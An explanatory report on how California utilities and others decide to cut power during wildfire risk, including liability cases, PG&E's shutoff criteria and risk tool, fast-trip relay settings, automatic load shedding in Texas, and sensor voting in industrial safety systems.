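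According to the Oregon Court of Appeals' opinion in *James v. Pacificorp* (2026), the jury also heard allegations of poor inspection and uncleared vegetation. The property owners claimed that the company should have cut power before lines came down, after it knew that some had fallen, and after fires had started. The verdict form asked, for each fire, whether the company's conduct was wrongful, so it does not show how much weight the jury gave to the failure to cut power.

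The causes of the fires are also partly in dispute. PacifiCorp accepted that contact between vegetation and its equipment started the 242 Fire and the Kimberling Fire, and it accepted responsibility for a fire at a school in Santiam Canyon. It disputed the alleged causes of the South Obenchain and Echo Mountain fires and of many others in the canyon. *Oregon jury orders PacifiCorp to pay $305M to wildfire victims* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Oregon Department of Forestry found that embers from another fire caused 12 of 19 fires in the canyon. Downed power lines caused the other seven, but the department concluded that these had not contributed to the spread of the large fires. The plaintiffs' lawyers call the department's report flawed.

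In April 2026 the appeals court reversed the verdict because the trial judge had told jurors they could assume that the evidence applied to every member of the class. The court did not decide whether leaving the power on was negligent. KLCC's *Wildfire survivors pack courtroom for PacifiCorp lawsuit* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 3 November, many of the state Supreme Court's justices seemed to doubt that the instruction had confused the jury.

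On 20 November the Oregon Supreme Court widened its review to all the errors PacifiCorp alleges, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026). The appeals court had overturned $1.25 billion in awards to 201 plaintiffs. Further damages trials are on hold, and the parties will file more briefs in early 2027. PacifiCorp has agreed to pay more than $2 billion to settle other claims over the 2020 fires.

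### Liability for the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles in January 2025. On 4 August 2026, investigators concluded that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Southern California Edison line had started it. Edison had already acknowledged in court that its equipment was probably associated with the ignition, according to KSL's *Southern California Edison tower sparked devastating LA County's Eaton fire, report finds*.

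The investigators also noted that Edison had kept nearby transmission lines on despite a forecast of "life-threatening" wind. The Los Angeles Times' *Key takeaways from investigation into Edison's role in the deadly Eaton fire* (2026) reports that the company replied that none of the lines met its criteria for a shutoff.

The line that arced had not carried power to customers since 1971, so Edison could not have prevented the fire by disconnecting that line alone. Lawyers for the victims allege that a surge on an active line nearby re-energised the idle line through a magnetic field. If so, switching off the active lines could have prevented the fire. The lawyers also allege that the equipment meant to send stray current from the idle line into the ground was broken. No court has ruled on these claims. Investigators cited eight violations, but the details are blacked out in the published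 report while the district attorney considers criminal charges. Edison says there is no basis for criminal liability.

California's doctrine of inverse condemnation can make a utility pay for property damage from a fire its equipment starts, even if the utility was not negligent. Edison argues that the doctrine does not cover a line that had been idle for so long. Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reports that Judge Laura Seigle refused in October to decide the question for either side without a trial, which is due in late January 2027.

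Edison is also paying some victims without a court judgment. T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026) reports that Edison's compensation programme had paid more than $625 million by 30 October.

Edison's shareholders may not bear the final cost. Because the state had approved Edison's fire-prevention plan, regulators will presume the company acted prudently unless someone proves otherwise. The Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026) reports that a $21 billion state fund would then cover Edison's liabilities. If regulators find the company acted imprudently, a 2019 law still caps the shareholders' share at $4.3 billion, unless the company showed conscious or wilful disregard for safety. Estimates of the total cost run to tens of billions of dollars.

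### How liability moves the threshold

An operator that considers only its own money will replace the full losses in the formula with the parts it has to pay. Let a be the share of a cut's harm that it pays for, and b its share of the fire loss. Its threshold is then

(a / b) × C / (e × L)

The ratio a / b has the same place in the formula as k. If the operator bears equal shares of the harm from cuts and the fire loss, its threshold minimises expected harm. It will cut too readily if it bears a smaller share of the harm from cuts, and wait too long to cut if it bears a smaller share of the fire loss.

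If an operator bears a tenth of the harm from a cut and all of the fire loss, its threshold for cutting power with five dependent people in the building falls from 20.4% to 2.0%. It would cut at a 10% risk, although that nearly doubles the total expected loss, from 0.055 to 0.1065. If it bears a tenth of the harm from a cut but only a thirtieth of the fire loss, its threshold with one dependent person rises from 4.2% to 12.7%, so it would wait at risks between those two figures when it should cut.

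Leaving aside limits on fire liability, California law pushes utilities towards cutting power. A utility that follows the rules may owe nothing for the harm a shutoff causes, although it loses revenue and pays its crews, while a fire can cost it billions even if it wasn't negligent. This gives the utility a reason to weigh harm from cutting less heavily than harm from waiting. The state fund and the liability cap weaken that incentive. If a fire cost $20 billion, a cap of $4.3 billion would leave shareholders with about a fifth of the loss, and a finding that the utility acted prudently would leave them with almost none.

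California's large utilities want the cap made permanent, arguing it would protect their credit ratings and keep borrowing costs down for customers. Jamie Court of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog says companies would lose their reason to take fire safety seriously. Edison denies that its focus on preventing fires would change. None of them provides data on how much liability affects shutoff decisions, and the effect can't be determined from the cases alone. Edison left its lines on in January 2025 even though a fire could expose it to enormous claims.

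Liu's worry about damages for shutoffs is justified if utilities already give full weight to the harm they cause. Adding damages would then count that harm twice, like setting k at 2. But if a utility considers mainly its own costs, damages would bring its threshold closer to the right one. The regulator found that PG&E had failed to weigh the risks of its 2019 shutoffs, which suggests that the second case is a real possibility.

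Following approved rules protects a California utility whether it cuts the power or leaves it on. It helps bar claims over a shutoff, and if the utility leaves the power on and a fire follows, a utility with an approved fire plan is presumed to have acted prudently. The safest course financially is therefore to follow the written criteria, even when local knowledge suggests otherwise. If those criteria don't account for people who depend on electricity, the threat of a lawsuit may do little to correct them.

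## How do power companies decide to cut power on a forecast?

A California utility uses written criteria to decide on a pre-emptive power cut, and those criteria also help protect it in court. After each public safety power shutoff, the utility must tell the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) what it measured, whom it warned and why it expected the shutoff to do more good than harm. Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E's) *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) describes the procedure the company followed that summer, from the first weather check to the final order.

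### The minimum conditions

PG&E's meteorologists divide its high-risk territory into hexagons of 0.7 square kilometres and check them for six conditions.

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in dead twigs ("10-hour fuel") | Below 9% |
| Moisture in dead branches ("100-hour fuel") | Below 12% |
| Greenness of the vegetation, on a satellite index | Below 0.36 |
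| Chance that a fire, once started, becomes catastrophic | Above 20% |

The hours are roughly how long the wood takes to adjust to drier or damper air. All six conditions must hold, and the company considers a shutoff only if more than 140 hexagons (about 98 square kilometres) meet its criteria. It also takes into account high-risk warnings from federal agencies.

PG&E's fixed limits rule out a shutoff in an area with a steady 18 mph wind, however dry it is, whereas under the threshold formula very dry fuel could make up for slightly weaker wind. The advantage of fixed limits is that anyone with the weather records can check afterwards whether they were met.

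PG&E set its limits using 31 years of climate data, and tested how different limits would have changed the number of shutoffs and the number of customers affected. The harm from outages therefore influenced the limits, but the limits stay the same on a day when the people affected are unusually vulnerable.

### The chance of a catastrophic fire

Where the minimum conditions hold, PG&E multiplies three estimates:

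chance of an outage × chance that the outage starts a fire × chance that the fire becomes catastrophic

A machine-learning model produces the first estimate from the weather, the trees tall enough to hit the line, the age of the poles and each location's history of outages. Its training data cover every hour since 2008 and about 650,000 outages. A second model, trained on outages since 2015, estimates how often an outage starts a fire. It accounts for whether the line has fast-trip settings, which cut the current almost as soon as a fault occurs. The third estimate, the Fire Potential Index, depends on weather, moisture, terrain and vegetation type.

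As an invented example, suppose a stretch of line has a 2% chance of an outage in the worst hour, one outage in 50 starts a fire, and one fire in four becomes catastrophic. The chance of a catastrophic fire in that hour is then 1 in 10,000. If each of the three estimates were 50% too high, the combined estimate would be more than three times the true chance.

Splitting the calculation lets PG&E use its outage records, which are far more plentiful than wildfire records. But a line that is already shut off cannot have an unplanned outage, so the records don't show what the wind would have done during some of the most dangerous hours of recent years. If the training data count those hours as windy ones in which nothing failed, the model will underestimate the risk.

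The company raises its estimate where inspectors have reported a hazardous tree or faulty equipment that nobody has fixed yet. An area qualifies for a shutoff if the result is above 6. A product of probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the 6 must be on a different scale and can't be compared directly with the threshold probabilities in the invented example.

### Dangerous fires that are unlikely to start

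An area can also qualify for a shutoff when its power lines will probably not start a fire, if simulations show that a fire there would exceed PG&E's limits. Technosylva, which analysed PG&E's 2019 shutoffs, simulates more than 100 million fires a day for PG&E, looking up to five days ahead. The limits are flames longer than 10 feet and a fire that spreads faster than about 600 metres an hour, during eight simulated hours. PG&E chose these two measures because they best matched the damage and deaths from past fires.

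This criterion is for ignitions that are hard to forecast, such as those caused by an animal or debris touching a wire. In the threshold formula, a large enough loss justifies a power cut even if its probability is low. But PG&E's criterion does not estimate that probability, and relies on the minimum conditions to exclude calm or damp days. It also measures how hard a fire would be to control and does not count the people in its path.

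Unrepaired equipment and hazardous trees can be a third reason to include an area. According to PG&E's flow chart, the company turns off power if any one of the three criteria is met, but according to the surrounding text, no single criterion requires a shutoff. In practice, PG&E seems to use the criteria to pick candidates for a shutoff, which people then review. For high-voltage transmission lines, that review includes several hours of work with the state's grid operator, because switching one off can endanger other utilities' supply.

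### The risk-benefit ratio

Once PG&E has a list of circuits, it uses a tool to compare the harm from a fire on each circuit with the harm from the shutoff. PG&E developed the tool after the regulator found that the company had not weighed the risks of its 2019 shutoffs.

| | Loss from a fire | Loss from a shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Most people affected in the simulations, times a fatality rate from national fire data | Customer-minutes without power, times a rate of equivalent fatalities per million customer-minutes |
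| Lost service | None | Number of customers and length of the outage |
| Money | Buildings affected in the simulations, times a cost per building | Cost of carrying out the shutoff, plus a set amount per customer |

PG&E converts each side into a score and divides the fire score by the shutoff score. A ratio above one supports the shutoff.

The inputs that PG&E lists do not include the chance that the line will start a fire. If the calculation leaves out that chance, a ratio of one between the loss from a fire and the loss from a cut is far too low a threshold for cutting power. In the invented building with five dependent people, a fire would cause 0.55 equivalent fatalities and a cut would cause 0.101. The ratio is 5.4, but the system should still leave the power on at a 10% risk of fire. If a cut removes 90% of that risk, the loss from a fire must be at least 11 times the loss from a cut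 to justify cutting power. At a 1% risk, it must be at least 111 times.

PG&E calls the fire side of the ratio a "risk". Risk normally means a loss multiplied by its probability, so PG&E may include the chance of ignition at a step it does not describe. Outsiders cannot tell what a ratio of one means without knowing whether PG&E includes that chance.

### What a minute without power costs

PG&E bases its rate of equivalent fatalities on its own shutoffs from 2019 to 2021 and on large outages elsewhere, including the 2003 blackout in New York, Superstorm Sandy and Hurricane Irma. PG&E does not state the rate in its description of the tool, and refers readers to a 2024 risk filing and a 2027 rate case for the full method.

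Other filings show parts of the method. PG&E (2020) counted a death as 1 equivalent fatality and a serious injury (one requiring a hospital stay) as 0.25. In its risk application, PG&E (2024) added the indirect harm long outages do to people's safety and began stating risks in dollars.

At a workshop the next month, PG&E (2024) presented expected wildfire losses of about $7.7 billion for 2027, assuming that shutoffs and fast-trip settings remain in use. Lost electricity service made up $5.5 billion of the total, direct harm to people $153 million and indirect harm $69 million. These are planning figures, not inputs to the shutoff tool, but they suggest that when a utility counts all losses in dollars, inconvenience and lost business can outweigh medical harm many times over. By contrast, almost all the harm from a cut in the invented example falls on dependent people.

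The 90 or so excess deaths in the New York blackout give a rough death rate for outages. If the city's three million or so households were without power for a day on average, the rate was about 0.02 deaths per million customer-minutes. At that rate, cutting off the 5,186 customers in July 2026 for 20 hours each would cause about 0.13 deaths. Counting deaths alone, that shutoff would be justified if it prevented a fire as deadly as the Eaton fire, which killed 19 people, and the chance of such a fire was at least about 0.7%. The death rate may be lower without a heatwave like New York's.

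A fixed rate per minute also fails to account for batteries. A one-hour cut to six homes counts the same as a six-hour cut to one home, although only the longer cut would outlast a four-hour battery.

PG&E gives extra weight to customers enrolled in Medical Baseline. It describes this weight as multiplying the length of their outage, but its formulas apply the weight only to lost service and money, not to deaths and injuries. If the formulas are accurate, the tool assigns a ventilator user a greater loss of service and money than a neighbour, but no higher risk of death or injury.

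### The final decision

About twelve hours before a planned shutoff, PG&E's staff switch from forecasts to live readings from weather stations, satellites and cameras. The Meteorologist-in-Charge summarises the evidence and the views of federal forecasters. The Officer-in-Charge, a company officer, decides whether to cut power.

The meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even for a circuit with a ratio below one. PG&E's reason is that the simulations cover only the first eight hours of a fire and can greatly understate the losses. Large wildfires do burn for days, but simulating longer fires would correct this problem more openly. The ratio does little to limit shutoffs if staff can set it aside whenever it is too low.

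In July 2026, the ratio was above one for all 24 distribution circuits on the list and for one of the two transmission lines. The other line served no customers, had no fire data, and was listed only because it was connected to the first. The ratio therefore gave PG&E no reason to leave any customer's power on.

### The last-resort rule

California's regulator, the CPUC, allows shutoffs only as a last resort. In *SCE's Public Safety Power Shutoff Program* (2025), a letter to Southern California Edison, Alice Reynolds, then the regulator's president, explained that this means "when the benefits of de-energization outweigh other public safety risks". That is close to the threshold formula. But "last resort" normally also means that nothing less harmful would work, so a shutoff whose benefits outweigh its risks may still not qualify. In the invented building, cutting all the power could be better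 than holding and still be wrong if switching off only the suspect circuit would remove the same risk.

PG&E says it considered alternatives before the July shutoff, such as trimming more vegetation and disabling automatic reclosers, which switch a line back on after a fault. It concluded that these would not reduce the risk enough, but gives no figures for how much each would have reduced it. Crews could not have cleared much vegetation with two days' notice.

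Whether a shutoff is a last resort depends partly on what the utility built beforehand, because the most effective alternatives require work months or years ahead. PG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Pre-Season Report* (2026) lists buried lines, switches that divide circuits into smaller sections, and 13 local microgrids. In July, measures such as switching and temporary generators kept the power on for about 22,784 customers who would otherwise have lost it, more than four times as many as the company cut off.

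### The shutoff of 15 July 2026

Winds from the sea usually bring damp air to the California coast and rarely meet PG&E's minimum conditions for cutting power. Until 13 July the company's meteorologists were more worried about dry thunderstorms, but then the forecasts changed. High pressure inland was holding back the damp sea air, while low pressure off the coast strengthened the wind.

The company opened its emergency centre on the morning of 14 July and decided on the shutoff at 12:30 the next day. It cut power to 5,186 customers in eight counties. The weather had cleared everywhere by 08:38 on 16 July, and crews took an average of 3.6 hours to restore power after inspecting the lines. The table compares this shutoff with the one PG&E carried out a month earlier.

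| | 10–11 June | 15–16 July |
|---|---|---|
| First signs of danger in the forecast | 4 days ahead | 2 days ahead |
| Customers who lost power | 4,256 | 5,186 |
| Of these, in Medical Baseline | 228 | 151 |
| Of these, with no advance notice | 11 | 16 |
| Customers warned who then dropped off the list | 786 | 2,618 |
| Cases of wind damage found | 5 | 0 |

Local governments and operators of critical facilities should normally get 48 to 72 hours' notice of a shutoff. In July, PG&E did not know which areas would be affected until that period had passed, so 89 local government bodies and 180 critical facilities missed the early notice. PG&E does not count these as failures, because the rules require the notice only "whenever possible". But with those extra hours, a county could have checked on residents or a water company could have found a generator.

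PG&E writes that several outside warnings supported its forecast. Federal fire forecasters rated the wind risk as high in parts of the Bay Area, and the National Weather Service issued a red flag warning, its alert for critical fire weather, for mountains in Santa Barbara County. But the service's Monterey and Hanford offices only mentioned elevated fire conditions in their forecasts and decided against issuing a watch or warning. The case for the shutoff was therefore less clear in some affected areas than in others.

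### What it means that crews found no damage

The strongest gusts near the affected lines reached 55 mph, so the forecast of strong wind was right. But crews who inspected the lines found no broken equipment and no branches on the wires that could have caused sparks. In June, they had found a broken conductor, a broken insulator and three broken tie wires, which hold a line to its insulators.

June's five cases came from 22 distribution circuits. At the same rate, July's 16 circuits would have had three or four, and the chance of finding none would have been about 3%. This calculation assumes the cases are independent, but one violent gust can cause several. Finding none in July is still some evidence that the wind was less dangerous to the lines that month, and PG&E's meteorologists could use it to improve their estimates for this unusual type of weather.

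Finding no damage does not show that the shutoff was a mistake. The officer had to decide on what was known at 12:30 on 15 July, and a justified precaution often turns out to be unnecessary. No damage was also the most likely finding in any area that qualified because of how a fire would spread there, since that criterion is meant for cases where ignition is unlikely. The inspection also does not prove that no fire would have started, because contact that makes a live wire throw sparks may leave no mark when the power is off.

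But finding no damage doesn't show that the shutoff was needed either. If a utility treats damage as proof that a shutoff was needed but disregards a lack of damage, its inspections can only confirm its decisions. It would be fairer for the utility to state before each shutoff how much damage the models predict, then compare the total predicted with the total found over a whole season.

### Warning people before knowing who they are

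A utility does not know who is at home or how well they would cope without power. Staged warnings partly make up for this by letting people act on what they know about themselves. PG&E aims to warn all customers 24 to 48 hours before a shutoff and again 1 to 4 hours before. It also sends messages when the power goes off, when the weather clears and when the power returns.

Some people respond by identifying themselves to PG&E. Customers who are not in Medical Baseline can register as vulnerable, and 129 of those on the July list had done so. Renters, carers and others without a PG&E account can sign up for alerts about any address, which helps the company reach them. Other people charge or borrow batteries, or go to a relative's home or one of the centres that PG&E opens during a shutoff. In the town of Lockwood, a wheelchair user with large animals could not easily leave, but could stay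 at home because PG&E supplied temporary generators.

A warning therefore reduces the harm from a cut without the utility having to measure that harm. Suppose the system in the invented example could warn the whole building, and three of the five dependent people left or found a battery. The threshold would fall from 20.4% to 8.3%, and a cut at a 10% risk would become the better choice. The system would not have to identify those three people, but it would need good reason to expect at least three to act, and there rarely is one with only an hour's warning.

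Earlier warnings are also less accurate, because forecasts are less certain further ahead. In July, about a third of the customers PG&E warned kept their power. A needless warning does far less harm than a needless power cut, but people may stop preparing if they get repeated needless warnings.

PG&E sends Medical Baseline customers and those registered as vulnerable an automated message every hour until they respond. If they don't respond, an employee rings their doorbell and leaves a notice on the door if nobody answers. Twice a day, the company gives county emergency managers a list of those who have not responded.

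PG&E reports that it successfully notified all 288 Medical Baseline customers on the July list, but it counts a notice left on the door as a success even if nobody has seen it. An automated system should treat such a notice like an unanswered call, not as confirmation that a person is safe.

PG&E had no valid contact details for the 16 customers who received no advance notice, and it does not count these cases as failures either. That may be a fair way to judge the company's performance, but the people in those homes still lost power without warning.

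### Southern California Edison's method

Southern California Edison (2025) relies more directly on wind speed. It sets a separate wind threshold for each distribution circuit, and lowers it if actual conditions look more dangerous or if a large event puts many circuits at risk. This lets engineers allow for a circuit's condition, but the threshold that applies to a household may also depend on how many other circuits are in danger that day.

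Power companies have reason to cut power earlier in a large event, because crews need time to switch off many circuits and several fires at once can leave firefighters short of resources. But a wide outage can also do more harm to each person, and under the threshold formula that is a reason to require a higher risk before cutting. Lowering the wind threshold also makes a large shutoff larger.

In 2025, Edison changed how it applies its fire danger index. It estimated that, with the same weather as in 2024, the new criteria would lead to shutoffs on 20% to 40% more days and make some shutoffs up to twice as large. Edison also added about 130,000 customers to the zone where it may cut power, according to LAist (2025). Its shutoffs affected about 34,000 customers in 2023, 137,000 in 2024, and nearly 526,000 in the first seven months of 2025. Much of the 2025 increase came from January's severe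 windstorms, but the estimate for unchanged weather shows that Edison also became less willing to accept fire risk.

### The regulator's complaint and Edison's reply

In her letter of 3 October 2025, CPUC president Alice Reynolds raised concerns about the size and length of Edison's shutoffs, recent changes to the shutoff criteria, and the quality of the warnings. Edison had carried out 20 shutoffs in 2024, compared with 14 by all the state's other electric utilities combined. Two shutoffs in January 2025 affected 515,589 customers and 10,174 critical facilities, and the longest lasted 15 days. Residents and officials had complained that some customers received no notice.

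Reynolds credited Edison with substantial improvements since 2018, including insulated wires and a program that supplies backup batteries. She ordered its leaders to meet state agencies every two weeks and show how they would make shutoffs smaller and shorter. She also wanted Edison to report separate shutoffs accurately, because merging several into one makes it harder to see how often people lose power.

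Edison's chief executive replied ten days later in *October 3, 2025 Letter Regarding SCE’s Public Safety Power Shutoff Program* (Powell, 2025). He accepted that the company had not always met expectations, but defended the January shutoffs, citing at least 97 cases of damage that could have started a fire if the lines had been live. That is about one case for every 5,300 customers who lost power, compared with one for every 850 in PG&E's June 2026 shutoff. The comparison is rough, because the two companies may count damage differently and Edison's figure is a minimum.

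The 97 cases are good evidence that some of the lines were dangerous. They don't resolve the complaint about size, because Powell did not say how many circuits had no damage or whether Edison could have left those on. They don't resolve the complaint about warnings either. A large shutoff also does not mean that a utility has switched off the right lines. That same January, Edison kept lines on near where the Eaton fire started.

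Southern California Edison's *2026 PSPS Action Plan* (May 2026) responds to the letter with further measures, including ways to judge whether the company's warnings have improved. The regulator can also impose fines. In November 2024, it approved penalties of about $2.3 million for Edison and $1.8 million for PG&E over shutoffs in 2021, according to the CPUC's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*. A utility may owe billions after a fire, so these fines do little to change the financial incentive to cut power.

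### How much risk to accept

The tool that PG&E used in July 2026 puts losses on a non-linear scale that emphasizes rare but very large disasters. On such a scale, one fire that kills 100 people can count for more than 100 separate deaths. If it counted as 300 deaths, the risk needed to justify a shutoff would fall by two-thirds.

Staff at the regulator criticised an earlier version of this approach. According to slides by the CPUC (2020), PG&E's scale and the high weight it gave to safety could imply spending $100 million to prevent one expected death, while US agencies at the time generally used values of around $10 million. The staff also objected that PG&E gave single estimates with no range of uncertainty.

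Large disasters arguably deserve extra weight, because a fire that destroys a whole town also takes away the hospital, the schools and the neighbours who would have helped. But a wildfire does its harm all at once, while a shutoff usually harms scattered individuals, so a scale that gives extra weight to concentrated losses will almost always favour cutting power, even if the expected number of deaths is the same on both sides.

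The value of lost service is also open to dispute. PG&E's 2024 filing relies on a calculator that estimates what interruptions cost customers. MGRA (2021), a San Diego County residents' group that takes part in the regulator's proceedings, had warned that this method mainly measures economic losses, not safety. It also said that research on long outages was very limited, and it asked state officials to develop a way to measure how much shutoffs harm customers.

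In 2026 the regulator and PG&E had still not settled how utilities should report these judgements. Under a new reporting template that took effect on 1 May, companies are asked to quantify the harm to customers and other residents and weigh it against the benefit for each circuit. On 30 June PG&E asked the regulator's staff to clarify the template. A month later, when it reported on the July shutoff, it was still answering the questions based on its "current understanding" of them.

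## Which cuts are already made with no human decision?

Devices on about 46,000 miles of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) lines, which supply around 2 million customers, can automatically cut the power in a fraction of a second, with no warning. The company's planned shutoffs require an officer's order.

### Fast-trip settings on power lines

A relay measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. On an ordinary day it waits briefly, so that a fuse nearer the fault can blow first and only a few homes lose power. Automatic equipment may then switch the line back on, in case a branch has touched the wire and fallen clear. Both steps keep more customers supplied, but in dry weather each extra moment of current makes it more likely that sparks will start a fire.

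Fast-trip settings make a power line's relay more sensitive and shorten the wait before it cuts power. If something touches the line, the power goes off within a tenth of a second, according to the CPUC's *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*. The relay measures only the electricity, so it cuts power whether the line feeds a pump or a ventilator.

People still decide when to use the settings. PG&E checks the fire risk each day and turns the settings on in areas with dry vegetation, low humidity and light winds. Its planned shutoffs are for strong wind. PG&E uses the forecast to make the relay more sensitive, but the power stays on unless the relay detects a fault.

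PG&E's *Utility Benchmarking of Fast Trip Schemes and Relay Technologies for Fire Mitigation* compares the settings at six western utilities:

- San Diego Gas & Electric trips a line when the current is 50% above the highest load of the past five years, after a delay of less than a hundredth of a second. Several devices may open for one fault, so more people can lose power than necessary.
- BC Hydro, in a Canadian trial, allowed half a second for faults to ground, partly to reduce false trips.
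- Avista, in Washington State, has three modes and moves a circuit to a stricter one as the fire risk rises. In the mildest, the line switches itself back on once after a fast trip. In the strictest, it stays off.

### How many fires the settings prevent

PG&E reported 68% fewer ignitions for 2022 and 65% fewer for 2024, but it used different baselines, so the figures don't show that its powerline safety settings became less effective. PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2025) bases the 2024 figure on lines with the settings, in conditions where a fire was more likely to be destructive, and compares it with the 2018 to 2020 average.

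The size of the fall in ignitions depends on the baseline. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) gives a 69% fall through 2025 for protected lines in dangerous conditions. It also reports 57 reportable ignitions across all conditions in high-fire-threat districts in 2025, about 58% below the 2019 to 2021 average. PG&E (2021) had earlier cited a 46% fall up to mid-October 2021, but on weaker evidence, because the settings had been in use only since 28 July and on less than half of the overhead miles in those districts.

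None of these comparisons has a control group. PG&E also buried lines, insulated wires and cleared trees during those years, although it attributes the recent decline mainly to fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs. The settings probably account for much of the two-thirds fall, given its size. A utility could measure the settings' effect better by turning them on for a random half of similar circuits on days when the case for using them is marginal.

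### How many outages they cause

The number of fast-trip outages stayed roughly stable from 2022 to 2025, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), written for the state regulator. The average customer outage lasted 137 minutes in 2025. Over the past few years, the average outage became 29% shorter and affected 15% fewer customers.

PG&E has published a rough count of needless trips for one related system, which detects electrical arcing from a fallen wire. Filsinger Energy Partners report that the system caused 217 outages in 2025, of which PG&E thinks 45 probably prevented an ignition. That is nearly four false positives for each true one, compared with nine in the invented example. In 2024 there were 360 outages and 55 likely preventions, a ratio of more than five to one. So even a device that reacts to direct evidence of a fault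 can cut power mostly in cases where no fire would have started.

PG&E found no cause for about 32% of outages under the main fast-trip programme. Some of these may have been needless, but in other cases a bird or branch may have touched the wire and been gone by the time a crew arrived. The share of outages caused by the company's own work rose from 4.5% to 13.7% over four years, though PG&E thinks better records may explain the increase.

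### What happens to medical customers

PG&E must report how many Medical Baseline customers each fast-trip outage affects, and how many people who need electricity for "necessary life functions". This information helps the regulator afterwards but doesn't affect the relay. It is also incomplete. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) explains that the company generally does not know which customers rely on an electric pump for water, unless they have documented it to claim a generator rebate.

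The average outage of 137 minutes is shorter than the three or four hours that an oxygen concentrator's battery often lasts, but some outages last much longer. They could last for days, according to CPUC's fact sheet *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2022). Without notice, people may have no chance to charge a battery or leave. To reduce the harm, PG&E provided more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent batteries in 2025 to customers at risk from fast trips or planned shutoffs.

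The harm from these settings has been studied less than the benefit. In November 2024, the state office that reviews wildfire plans told PG&E to improve its evaluation of how the settings affect safety (Energy Safety, 2024).

Regulators also have fewer rules for these automatic cuts than for planned ones. Edison paid a penalty of almost $7.9 million for violations in its January 2025 shutoffs, many involving warnings to customers. For fast-trip settings, CPUC (2026) acknowledges that its formal guidance "has been limited". Local energy providers and rural counties asked the CPUC to adopt rules in 2022, but the three large utilities opposed the request. The CPUC held a workshop and closed the proceeding in December 2024. It still has no general requirement for all three utilities to report these outages separately.

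### How PG&E reduced needless trips

Before 2025, PG&E turned on the sensitive settings and left them on all fire season on about a third of its inland circuits. It now turns them on and off as the risk changes. It has also added switches that divide lines into shorter sections, so one fault disconnects fewer people. Over three years, it installed more than 3,600 animal guards.

In a 2025 trial, crews could check the latest weather after a trip and, if rain had lowered the fire risk, switch the line back on without first patrolling it. Filsinger Energy Partners report 11 successful uses. Two restored power within five minutes, and the other nine took about 21 minutes on average. Restoring power quickly can be dangerous where conditions haven't improved. In 5 of 39 ignitions from 2025 that the monitor reviewed, the suspected cause was a crew switching power back onto a fault after vegetation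 had touched the line.

For the most dangerous days, PG&E is testing even faster trips on 10 circuits. Removing the remaining delay cuts the time to clear a fault from about 0.15 seconds to 0.07, and the energy released by up to 55%. PG&E is running the trial because 11 of 20 ignitions in extreme conditions from 2022 to 2025 involved devices with a delay of more than 0.06 seconds. That count leaves out the faults those devices handled without causing a fire, so it is weak evidence about the benefit of a shorter delay. The laboratory measurements of fault energy are a better reason for the trial.

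### Cutting some customers off to save the grid

Relays also disconnect customers when the whole grid is short of power. North American grids run at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles of current a second. If demand exceeds supply, the turbines slow down and the frequency falls. Generators then start to disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the entire grid.

Under-frequency load shedding stops the fall by disconnecting blocks of customers. The speed of the fall depends on the size of the shortage and on how much energy is stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a grid suddenly loses a tenth of its supply, and its machines store enough energy to meet full demand for four seconds. The frequency initially falls at

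60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 hertz per second

At that rate the frequency would reach 59.3 hertz in about a second, which leaves no time to telephone anyone. In Texas in early 2021, relays were set to disconnect 5% of demand at that level, another 10% at 58.9 hertz and another 10% at 58.5. Each relay measures the frequency at its own substation, so it works without instructions from a control room.

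Utilities protect critical customers by choosing in advance which circuits to leave out of automatic cuts. This may keep a hospital's power on, but someone using a ventilator at home on an ordinary circuit has no such protection. On 9 August 2019, Britain's automatic system worked as designed when it disconnected about 1.1 million customers after several generators failed. The grid recovered quickly, but Newcastle Airport was among those cut off.

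A fixed rule can also fail when the problem is not the one its designers planned for. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, automatic load shedding operated but did not prevent the collapse. Excessive voltage played a large part in the collapse, and disconnecting customers does not correct high voltage and can raise it further.

### The exemption list in Texas

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled gas wells and power stations across Texas while demand for heating rose. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, just above the level that would have triggered automatic power cuts. Control room staff ordered the cuts that followed, but the utilities carried them out using lists of protected circuits they had drawn up beforehand, as an automatic system would.

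Those lists left out much of the gas industry. A joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that most of the gas production and processing sites they surveyed had no protection from the cuts. Some sites lost power and so sent less gas to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. Frozen equipment caused more of the gas shortage than the power cuts did.

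Sites were generally listed only if their owners applied, and many had not. Registers of medical equipment have the same weakness. An automatic system using the same list would have made the same mistake and left people even less time to notice it.

Exempting some customers also makes outages longer for others. In 2021, Texas utilities kept critical circuits on and reserved others for automatic shedding. This left too few circuits to rotate the outages, so some households had no power for days while others never lost it. A Texas law passed later that year required state regulators to identify critical gas sites.

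### Voting between sensors in industrial plants

Refineries and chemical plants have safety shutdown systems that work separately from the normal controls. Sensors measure a quantity such as pressure, and when the readings pass a limit, a controller uses a valve or switch to stop the process. The system can fail to stop the process when the danger is real, called a missed trip, or stop it when nothing is wrong, called a spurious trip.

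Engineers can reduce either error by using several sensors and deciding how many must agree. Suppose each sensor misses a real danger 2% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of checks when there is no danger, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Sensors that must agree | Missed trips | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 2% | 5% |
| Either of two | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Both of two | 3.96% | 0.25% |
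| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.73% |

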